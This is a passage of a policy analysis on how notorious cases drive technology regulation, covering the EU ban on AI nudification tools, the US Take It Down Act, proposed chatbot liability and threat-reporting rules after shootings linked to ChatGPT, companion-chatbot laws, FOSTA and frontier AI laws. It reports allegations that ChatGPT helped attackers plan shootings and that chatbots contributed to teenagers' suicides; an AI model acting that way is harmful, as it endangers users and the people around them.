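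EDRi's paper predicts this kind of over-filtering, and lists consensual adult content, sex workers and information about sexual health among what it is likely to affect. It also argues that a company shouldn't be liable merely because somebody can trick or adapt its general-purpose system, which is largely the regulation's position too. Most wrongly blocked requests cause only brief annoyance, while a single fake nude can do lasting damage, so 9% precision may be acceptable. The burden is greater for people whose lawful work involves bodies, because the filter will block them repeatedly. Checking consent has its own drawback, since a sex worker might have to give a website identity documents to prove it.

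On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Anyone can comment on the draft until 8 January 2027. The new guidelines will supplement earlier ones on the AI Act's other prohibitions, which the Commission describes as non-binding, leaving the final word to the EU's Court of Justice. Companies had to prepare for the ban without even a draft explanation. An undressing site hardly needs guidance to know that the ban covers it, but the lack of guidance matters quite a lot to a developer of general image tools.

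### The small sites

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. A first-day check can't show that a ban has failed, but the operators had more than four months to leave after the ban was published.

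The same investigation shows how hard the law will be to enforce. To avoid undressing a real person, the testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment and six showed a nude for free. But the law allows realistic nudes of people who don't exist. The test makes it likely that the sites would do the same to a real woman, but doesn't prove it. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photos or get legal protection for tests with pictures that volunteers donate.

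The penalties work better against large companies than small ones. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the higher of the two figures applies to large firms and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A large platform therefore faces a maximum fine of at least €35 million, while a site with €2 million in annual turnover faces a maximum of €140,000. If its owner expects a one in ten chance of paying that, the expected cost is €14,000, less than the site takes in during an average week. The lower maximum makes sense for a small business that misjudges a difficult rule, but much less for one that exists to break it.

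The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest platforms, so it should be responsible for Grok. National authorities handle most of the small sites. Germany's network regulator has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the AI Act, according to Koever, but that work covers much more than undressing tools.

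Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Only eight, all women, had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. Often, they instead found a page about a politician that linked to an undressing app beside her biography or portrait. They conclude that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest platform duties apply only to the largest firms.

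Like robocallers, these sites need other companies. Mantzarlis found that they rely on Google and on Cloudflare, which helps keep websites online, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. At least two sites send users' photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want to go further and impose duties on payment firms, web hosts and the companies that register site names. Such duties are probably the most promising way to reach offshore sites, because an operator who ignores a German fine still has to collect money from German customers.

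### Removing the pictures afterwards

The US federal Take It Down Act focuses on the images instead of the tools. The notorious case behind it was that of Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 in 2023 when a classmate used an AI app to make fake nudes of her and her friends. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the bill, said that Snapchat had taken nearly nine months to remove them. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

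The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act doesn't ban building or selling undressing tools, and it applies to a fake only when someone publishes it or threatens to.

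The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and other critics say that the removal duty invites platforms to take down lawful pictures too. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, while the Act protects platforms that remove a lawful picture in good faith. If a wrongful removal costs a platform $1 in lost business, the platform saves money by removing any picture with more than about a one in 50,000 chance of being covered. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to appeal and sets no specific penalty for false reports. Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

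The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for a federal crime of this kind, also objected to the removal duty, so the criticism comes from advocates for victims as well as from people who put speech first. A right of appeal and a penalty for knowingly false reports would address much of this criticism without slowing removal.

The two approaches complement each other. The EU's ban could prevent fakes from being made, while the American law only requires their removal, but the ban does little for a woman when a fake of her is already online. EU law requires platforms to act on illegal content once they know about it but, as Shultz and colleagues point out, sets no fixed deadline. The United States and Britain now both allow 48 hours.

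## Duties on chatbot makers after their users' crimes

An undressing tool makes the harmful picture itself, but when a user of a general chatbot commits a violent crime, the company behind the chatbot may look like a bystander or an accomplice. Lawmakers in Florida and Canada have proposed rules for such companies after two mass shootings linked to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### Two shootings and two accusations

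On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured five at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

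Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while failing to address internal warnings (State AG Report, *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*). In August a survivor of the shooting sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In its defence to a similar suit, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

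On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before dying by suicide. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said its software had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and staff had reviewed it. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning". The attacker also had a second account, which came to light after the shooting.

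Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

Florida accuses the product of taking part in a crime, while the first complaint in Canada was that a company had kept quiet about a danger it had seen. A duty to report threats would answer the Canadian complaint but would do little about a chatbot that gives an attacker useful advice. In September 2026, news reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker too. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised action that autumn but did not make clear whether he meant an existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). British Columbia's attorney general had already asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian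 Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*).

OpenAI changed its rules much faster than either government could legislate. It had already loosened its threshold for calling the police some months before the attack became public, according to Global News. After Canadian ministers threatened regulation, it promised to report credible threats even when a user names no target or date (Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*). The company also said it would now refer to police the account it had banned in June 2025. In May it announced updates to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds over time. These policies are voluntary, so OpenAI can reverse them and its competitors don't have to copy them.

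### Four kinds of duty

| Duty | Whom it binds | Innocent users it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for a user's crime | Makers, and perhaps owners and distributors, of the chatbot involved | None directly, though companies may refuse more lawful requests |
| Reporting threats | Companies that run chatbots | Everyone whom a company wrongly reports |
| Monitoring all users | Companies that run chatbots | Every user |
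| Design rules | Makers or operators, often only above a certain size | Every user, usually slightly |

Uthmeier proposed the liability rule on 8 September 2026. It would make companies that own, control or distribute an AI product liable if the product "participates in a crime", according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Courts could fine a company, make it pay victims, place it under outside monitoring, or suspend its business in Florida. The legislature is not due to meet until March 2027. Uthmeier's office did not release the full text, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

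Most of the rule's scope therefore depends on how it defines "participates", and nobody outside his office has seen that definition. Prosecutors who charge a person with aiding a crime normally have to show that the helper meant it to happen. OpenAI presumably did not want anyone shot, so a law that kept this requirement would rarely apply. Without it, a law could punish a company because a future murderer asked its chatbot an ordinary question about guns. Something in between seems more sensible, such as holding a company liable if it knew its product was helping people plan attacks and failed to fix it.

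The word "distributes" could also cover a shop that puts another company's chatbot on its website, or a site that hosts open models, though neither can do much about how the model behaves. Uthmeier's proposal mentions companies with "practical control" over design, training, deployment and safety settings, and limiting the law to those companies would set a better boundary.

Ordinary lawsuits already offer some of what he wants, because OpenAI, unlike the gunman, is easy to sue and able to pay. The new penalties would add the most when victims can't prove their losses or a company treats damages as a routine expense.

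### What a reporting duty would do

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence, and its detector finds 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. With these invented numbers, the detector would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,100 flagged people would be planning violence.

No police force could usefully investigate that many people, and the 90 real cases would be hard to find among them. A company can reduce the number by having staff read each flagged conversation. It can then set a higher bar, for example by reporting only people who seem to have a specific plan. The table assumes that reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 20% of the real cases. It also assumes that the higher bar then removes 95% of the remaining false alarms and half of the remaining real cases.

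| What reaches the police | People reported | Actual planners | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the detector flags | 100,090 | 90 | 0.09% | 90% |
| Cases that reviewers also find worrying | 1,072 | 72 | 6.7% | 72% |
| Only cases with a specific plan | 86 | 36 | 42% | 36% |

Human review can rule out most false alarms with fairly little labor. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per case, 100,090 cases take about 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 people working full time for a year. But strangers would then read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people.

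The Tumbler Ridge case falls between the second and third rows. The software flagged the account and a person reviewed it, but it did not meet the bar for calling the police. The case therefore supports lowering that bar rather than scanning more. In the example, moving from the third row to the second would mean reporting 36 more planners and 950 more innocent people, or about 26 innocent people for each additional planner.

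That may well be a good trade if a police visit can stop a shooting. It is worse if most plans would never have been carried out, or if officers can do little before anyone breaks a law. A visit can also do harm. OpenAI had defended its caution partly by warning that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). The attack alone is not enough to tell how often each of these things happens, because it provides no information about other users OpenAI banned for violent talk who never hurt anyone.

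A better detector would help mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% removes 90,000 innocent people from the first row, while finding every planner instead of 90% adds only ten names. All the figures also depend on planners continuing to talk to the chatbot. Once they knew about the reports, some would stop or switch to an open model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation.

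Canada's main proposal is *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced on 10 June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the national police, but it would not impose a duty to report. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury, a lower threshold than the "imminent and credible risk" in OpenAI's old policy. Each company would also have to give the Commission a safety plan that includes its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of times it has notified them.

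Law professor Michael Geist prefers this kind of transparency to mandatory police reports (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). The bill could also require disclosure of how many reports turned out to be justified, which would add little burden. Without that number, a company that sends the police 1,000 useless reports looks more diligent than one that sends 50 good ones.

### The privacy objection

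Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that the bill amounts to monitoring everyone. A chatbot would have to interrupt anyone who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Neilson reasons that companies can't find those conversations without examining a vast number of lawful ones. Because the duties are vague and penalties can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, they would also report doubtful cases to the police. People might then stop asking chatbots about terrorism, crime or their own mental health.

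The incentive he describes is real, since failing to report a killer harms a company far more than wrongly reporting a novelist. But he overstates what the bill requires. Operators need not search proactively for harmful content, and they have a defence if they took due care. The interruption rule directs the user to a crisis service where a person can respond, and does not send the conversation to anyone. A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so it can offer a helpline without any employee reading the exchange.

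Another reply is that the monitoring already happens. OpenAI was scanning conversations in 2025 with no Canadian law requiring it, so a law could improve privacy by limiting who may read flagged chats, how long a company keeps the ones it clears, and what the police receive without a warrant. This is a good reply, but people who dislike one company's policy can choose another service, while a legal duty on every large company would leave them only small services or software on their own machines. A determined attacker is more likely than a worried teenager to make the effort to switch to those.

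The strongest case is for letting companies report what they find, and requiring them to do so only when the danger is serious and specific. A duty to search everybody's conversations looks much harder to justify, and Canada's constitution is likely to count against it too. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, explains that a law authorising searches may intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

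### Design rules in Canada's bill

The interruption rule is one of several design duties in C-34. A company would also have to reduce the risk that its chatbot encourages violence or self-harm, pretends to be human, or poses as a doctor or lawyer. The detector from the example would do far less damage under the interruption rule than in a reporting system. If it wrongly flagged 100,000 people, they would see a crisis message they didn't need rather than risk a visit from the police.

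These duties would apply to publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship and have more users than a threshold the government would set later. The government could also designate a smaller service that poses a significant risk. Combining the two is sensible because a size threshold alone would leave out a small chatbot that specialised in violent fantasies. The bill would not cover a model that someone runs privately at home. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. One MP defended this by saying that settling them all would take a 1,500-page bill.

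Under the clause on harmful social media content, companies need not take measures that unreasonably limit users' expression, but the chatbot duties include no such exception. The Commission would have to consider free expression and privacy when it writes regulations, which is weaker protection. Parliament could add the same exception to the chatbot part.

Much of C-34 is older than the shooting. Its regulator and social media duties resemble those in a 2024 bill that lapsed in January 2025, but the chatbot rules are new. Its most debated measure would keep under-16s off each social media platform until the platform satisfied the regulator that its safeguards for children were adequate. The measure would not have affected the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who was 18, but the minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited the shooting when he defended the bill before a committee in late November. The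 committee is expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and the government has the votes to decide which pass. As of 5 December 2026, neither Canada nor Florida had enacted a law in response to these shootings.

### Companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, followed suicides rather than attacks on others. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the Character.AI app. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Their parents blamed the products and sued the companies. The maker is the obvious party to hold responsible because the alleged harm happens inside the conversation and there is no criminal for the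 police to find. California's law of October 2025 requires companies that run such chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a person. New York has a similar law. In Florida, a House bill proposed a warning notice and referrals to the national suicide helpline, and a bill described in the law review note *Mind the Gap* proposed more parental control. A third, the Senate's *SB 1344* (2026), included age checks and died in committee in March. Most users of these products will never be suicidal, but a reminder or a helpline number is only a small inconvenience to them. Age checks are a bigger burden, since adults may have to prove their age as well.

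## What keeps a rule narrow: the cases compared

After two teenagers' suicides, California required chatbot companies to have a crisis procedure and issue regular reminders. By contrast, suspicion of one Chinese drone maker led the FCC to bar all new foreign drones. The table compares these cases with the others from telecommunications, cryptocurrency, gaming and AI.

| Notorious case | First target | Later change of scope | Would the rule have bound the offender? | Measured result |
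|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE | The named makers | Widened to affiliates, then to devices with their parts | Yes | Nearly $5 billion in removal claims |
| DJI | The named maker | Widened to all foreign-made drones, then eased by exemptions | Yes, for new models | None published |
| TP-Link | One maker, under investigation | Widened to all foreign-made home routers, then eased by approvals | Yes, but not the hackers whom officials cited | None published |
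| Abramovich's robocalls | One caller | Widened to every phone company | Only through the companies that carried his calls | About as many robocalls in 2026 as in 2021 |
| Fake Biden calls | Calls with AI voices and no consent | None | Yes, but a 1991 law already did | None published |
| Silk Road | Firms that hold or trade customers' coins | Narrowed a little in drafting | On paper | About two dozen firms approved by mid-2020 |
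| TerraUSD | Coins backed only by their maker's own token | Widened to a licence for all payment stablecoins | Doubtful | Main provisions not yet in force |
| FTX | Exchanges serving Americans | None, as the bill stalled | Doubtful, since it was offshore | No federal law |
| Tornado Cash | The named service | Treasury withdrew the listing and proposed a reporting rule for all mixing | In name, but the software kept running | Inflow fell 68% in 30 days; thieves later returned |
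| *Star Wars Battlefront II* | Paid random boxes in any game | None | No, it had dropped them | 82 of the top 100 iPhone games had them in 2022 |
| Betting debts and suicides in India | Games of chance | Widened to games of skill | Legal firms yes, illegal networks no | Legal firms stopped; 2,000 betting apps reportedly remain |
| Columbine | Violent games sold to minors | Supreme Court struck it down | Hardly, as parents could still buy the games | Never took effect |
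| DeepSeek | One firm's AI on government devices | Widened to AI firms from four countries | Yes, on government systems | None published |
| Grok's undressed images | AI tools that make intimate fakes | Safeguard condition softened in drafting | Only for images showing nudity | Nine of ten big sites still open on the first day |
| Elliston Berry's classmate | Publishers of intimate fakes, and platforms that keep them up | None | Yes | A first conviction |
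| Shootings linked to ChatGPT | Chatbot makers | Still proposals | Unsettled | No law yet |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | Companion chatbots | None | Probably | None published |

Six of these seventeen cases began with action against a named firm, person or service. Five of the six widened, and the sixth, Tornado Cash, ended with a withdrawn listing and a proposal for a broader rule. The two American rules that ban an act (using an AI voice without consent, and publishing an intimate fake) have not widened. This is probably because a ban on an act already covers anyone who commits it later, so it doesn't have to be extended to each successor as a ban on a named party does. Prosecutors could charge James Strahler of Ohio under the Take It Down Act, for example, without first adding his name to a list. He pleaded guilty to publishing AI fakes, apparently the first conviction under that law,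 according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law*.

The new rules mostly constrained suppliers who wanted to keep selling to Americans. They added much less against criminals, whom older laws often covered already. Prosecutors or regulators punished Abramovich, Ulbricht, Bankman-Fried and Kramer without using the rules their conduct prompted.

The last column contains little data. Only robocalls and Tornado Cash have a count of the activity itself over time, and both counts mix lawful use with misuse. The table therefore can't show whether broad or narrow rules worked better, but it can help test why some rules spread.

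### Why rules spread

One explanation is that lawmakers mistake the notorious case for the norm. This fits the two big gaming laws best. California restricted violent games after school shootings, although few school attackers had shown an interest in them, and India cited suicides when it banned games that many people played for small stakes. The explanation fits almost all the other cases badly. Congress left lawful robocalls alone, Grok's misuse was common, and the drone ban was partly industrial policy, which doesn't require any view about how many drone owners are criminals. The explanation is also hard to refute, because lawmakers who made this mistake would probably still give better reasons in public.

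Another explanation is that when offenders cannot be found or deterred, the law binds someone who can be. Robocalls and the Treasury's proposed reporting rule for mixers fit this almost perfectly, but cryptocurrency licences do not. Ulbricht was already in custody when New York announced its licensing hearing, and Bankman-Fried's conviction did not end the push to license exchanges. DJI's case does not fit either, since the company is easy to find and is suing the government. India's Act also binds the firms within reach, but illegal betting sites don't depend on those firms the way a robocaller depends on a phone company.

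The remaining explanation for a broad rule is that a broad draft was ready or an industry wanted one. Call signing and the stablecoin licence both fit, since they were planned before Congress acted. But work on the FCC's ruling on AI voices had also begun early, and that ruling was narrow. A ready draft therefore explains a rule's speed better than its breadth. Industry support doesn't consistently explain breadth either. Bankman-Fried wanted a federal licence, but many New York firms disliked the licence they got, and India's gaming companies lost their main business.

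None of the three explains every case in the table. Reach seems to be the best guide to who ends up with the duty, and the ready draft to what the duty is. The mistaken norm may matter more for whether lawmakers act at all, which is hard to see in a table of rules and proposals.

### What went with narrower rules

The clearest help in keeping a rule narrow was a marker of risk that officials could check in advance, such as whether an inverter has a communications link or a crypto firm holds customers' money. But regulators don't always use a good marker when one is available. The router ban is based on where routers are made instead of whether they get security updates.

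A safeguard condition kept the EU's ban on undressing tools from covering every image generator. This is only one enacted example, and the condition replaced a dispute about which products to ban with one about which safeguards are adequate.

Organised opposition narrowed rules where officials had to answer it. New York took comments first and narrowed its licence while drafting it, whereas the FCC narrowed its drone and router listings only after making them. India's trade groups lost despite organised, vocal opposition.

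On review, judges threw out California's games law and the sanctions on Tornado Cash's unalterable contracts, while regulators narrowed their own rules but kept them. Courts can also narrow a law by interpreting it. None of the seventeen cases shows this well, but a law outside the set does.

### Backpage and FOSTA

Backpage was a classified-advertising website. Craigslist, the previous leader in sex advertising, closed its adult section in September 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and the trade moved to Backpage. Some of the people in Backpage's sex ads were children. Trafficking survivors sued Backpage but lost because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what their users post.

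In March 2018 Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The votes were 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate, according to KQED's *Craigslist Shuts Down Personals Section After Congress Passes Bill on Trafficking*. FOSTA makes it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is ten years, or 25 if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards that it is contributing to trafficking. FOSTA also removes Section 230's protection against survivors' lawsuits and state prosecutions when the underlying conduct breaks federal trafficking law.

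Given the conditions above, one would expect a broad rule. FOSTA does not exempt sites with good protections against traffickers. The Internet Association, which lobbied for the largest web companies, dropped its opposition in November 2017 after the Senate changed its version of the bill. The Act is limited by the operator's intent, but nobody outside a company can check intent in advance, and the company's lawyers can't be sure how a jury will see it.

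A safeguard condition might not have been easy to apply to Backpage either, because some witnesses saw its moderation as protection and prosecutors came to see it as concealment. In 2013 federal prosecutors wrote a memo noting testimony that the site made substantial efforts to prevent crime. ABC News' *Backpage.com founder Michael Lacey sentenced to 5 years in prison* reports that the judge at the owners' later trial barred them from mentioning the memo. By then the government was arguing that Backpage's moderators deleted words that signalled sex for money and posted the advertisements anyway.

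Federal authorities shut Backpage down without FOSTA. They seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before President Trump signed the Act, and the Justice Department announced a 93-count indictment of seven people. As The New Republic points out, the charges relied on the Travel Act, an older law against using interstate commerce for crimes such as prostitution. But the older laws had left survivors unable to sue.

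Prosecutors hardly used the new FOSTA offence at first. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted at least 11 federal cases against operators of such sites from 2014 to 2020. By March 2021 only one case, against the owner of CityXGuide, included the aggravated FOSTA charge. A 2019 case included the basic charge, but the judge acquitted the defendant of it before the jury could decide. No court had awarded a survivor damages under the new offence. Justice Department officials told the auditors that the law was new and that racketeering and money-laundering charges had worked well. Gretta Goodwin, who led the review, said in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it "may be premature" to call FOSTA of little use after three years.

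Companies reacted much faster than prosecutors. Two days after Congress passed the bill, Craigslist closed all its American personal ads, including the sections that had nothing to do with sex. "Any tool or service can be misused," it said in a statement quoted by The Week's *Craigslist shuts down personal ads after passage of sex trafficking bill*. Those ads earned Craigslist little or nothing, so even a tiny chance of prosecution was enough reason to drop them. It also closed its therapeutic services section, and Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, lost many of his clients as a result.

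Techdirt's *SESTA's First Victim* (2018) recalls that supporters had promised the law would affect only sites that wilfully supported trafficking. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the bill's sponsors were nonetheless content with the closures. Reddit also banned users from arranging certain transactions that week, but Techdirt thought the link to the law was unclear. FOSTA's intent requirement makes its text fairly narrow, but fear of its penalties had a much wider effect.

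Many of the sites that sold sex advertising moved overseas, mainly to Europe. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by the GAO, agents had become significantly less able to find victims and traffickers. Backpage had usually answered legal requests, while foreign sites might take months or years to do so. The GAO could not separate the effect of FOSTA from that of the seizure of Backpage. Studies mentioned in Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* suggest that losing the websites probably put sex workers in more danger by pushing some of them onto the street, though this too is hard to attribute to FOSTA alone.

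Prosecutors did win one important case with the new offence. Wilhan Martono owned CityXGuide, which users described as taking over where Backpage left off. In August 2021 he became the first person to plead guilty under FOSTA, and he received more than eight years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2022). Backpage's owners went to prison under the older laws. The Justice Department's *Three Owners of Notorious Prostitution Website Backpage Sentenced* reports that in August 2024 a judge gave Michael Lacey five years and Scott Spear and John Brunst ten each, after a jury convicted them of offences that included money laundering. They appealed, and *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (Corn-Revere and Grant, 2025), filed in June 2025 on behalf of several free-speech groups, supported them.

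A federal appeals court in Washington has since narrowed FOSTA. *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (Judge Millett, 2023) upheld the Act but read "promote or facilitate" to mean aiding and abetting, as in ordinary criminal law. On that reading, the Act does not apply to people who campaign for legal prostitution, give sex workers safety advice or archive old web pages. The ruling removed much of the reason for the 2018 closures, but it came five years later.

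Survivors still find it hard to sue. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* (2026), a woman sued pornography sites that had carried videos of her abuse as a child. Two of the three judges ruled that FOSTA lifts a site's protection only if the site itself knowingly took part in trafficking, and that turning a blind eye is not enough. The third judge would have let the trafficking claim go ahead because the woman alleged that the company shared profits with the channel that distributed the videos. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it applies a test that the same court set in a 2022 case about Reddit. By contrast, an appeals court in New Orleans held in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect Salesforce from a suit over the business software it sold to Backpage.

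FOSTA supports a modified form of the explanation about reach. Prosecutors could find Backpage's owners, but survivors needed someone they were allowed to sue, so Congress allowed suits against any platform that broke the trafficking law. The mistaken-norm explanation fits less well, because Congress criticised sites that promote prostitution in its findings but did not claim that most websites do. The table also leaves out penalties, and two rules with the same written scope can have very different effects if one carries a 25-year sentence and the other a modest fine.

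### Notorious cases with no new rule

The table is a poor sample because every case in it led at least to a proposal, and most led to a rule. It has only seventeen cases, and three of them are not independent of each other because they went through the same FCC list. All the cases are famous, and rules that stay narrow probably attract less attention, so the table may exaggerate how often rules spread. Deciding what counts as the "first target" also takes judgement, especially where several bodies were working at once. Cases after which lawmakers did little or nothing are the most useful check.

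On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Three days later Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced a bill on violent video games, but it died when the session of Congress ended in early January, according to MCV's *Violent games bill dies without a vote*. He tried again that month. The bill would only have had the National Academy of Sciences study whether violent games and television harm children, without restricting anyone.

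The Senate Commerce Committee approved the second version unanimously in July 2013. A year after the shooting, Common Sense Media's *One Year After Newtown* was still urging Senate leaders to hold a vote, and the last major action listed in ProPublica's *S.134* dates from that month. The bill never became law, and a Missouri legislator's proposed 1% sales tax on games rated Teen or Mature also failed.

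The *Brown* decision, 18 months before the shooting, probably explains why Rockefeller asked only for a study. Gameranx quoted him complaining about such rulings and saying they showed the need to "do more". So court review may narrow rules before anyone drafts them. But court review doesn't explain why even the proposal for a study failed, despite a horrifying event, a draft within three days and support from both parties.

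In 2009 police accused a Boston medical student of killing a woman he had met through Craigslist's "erotic services" section. Craigslist renamed the section, promised stricter screening and closed it the next year. Congress did not change websites' legal protection until it passed FOSTA. Companies can remove the demand for a law by changing their own practices, as game makers did when they adopted age ratings. But when Craigslist closed the section, the advertisements moved to Backpage, so the absence of a law does not show that the problem was solved.

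FTX also belongs partly in this group. Four years after one of the largest frauds in American history, Congress has passed no law on crypto exchanges. If many notorious cases end like this, a vivid case is a much weaker cause of rules than it appears from the table. The conditions that accompany narrow rules may also prevent rules altogether. Organised opposition and the prospect of losing in court can stop a bill as easily as narrow it, and a comparison that starts from finished rules would miss the bills that were stopped.

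## Whom the frontier AI laws now cover

Opposition also stopped California's first bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No notorious case prompted the bill, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent "critical harms" that had not yet happened, such as an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them for damages after a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

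Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Its sponsors had made many concessions by then. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. But SB 53 still covers only the largest models, so the veto changed developers' obligations far more than it changed which developers are covered.

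### How the laws measure a model

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. This takes many operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while 100,000 such chips working together would take less than two weeks.

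Lawmakers chose computation as the marker because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later training the developer applies to the model. The law covers only a "foundation model", one that is trained on a broad set of data, has general output and can adapt to many tasks.

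| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | The same | All general-purpose models, with a presumption of "systemic risk" above 10^25 |
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | The same | Providers of systemic-risk models, whatever their revenue |
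| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

Under SB 53, every "frontier developer", large or small, must publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for and limits catastrophic risk, but the state does not set the safety standard itself.

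SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and failed to report an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under it. The same is true of New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026).

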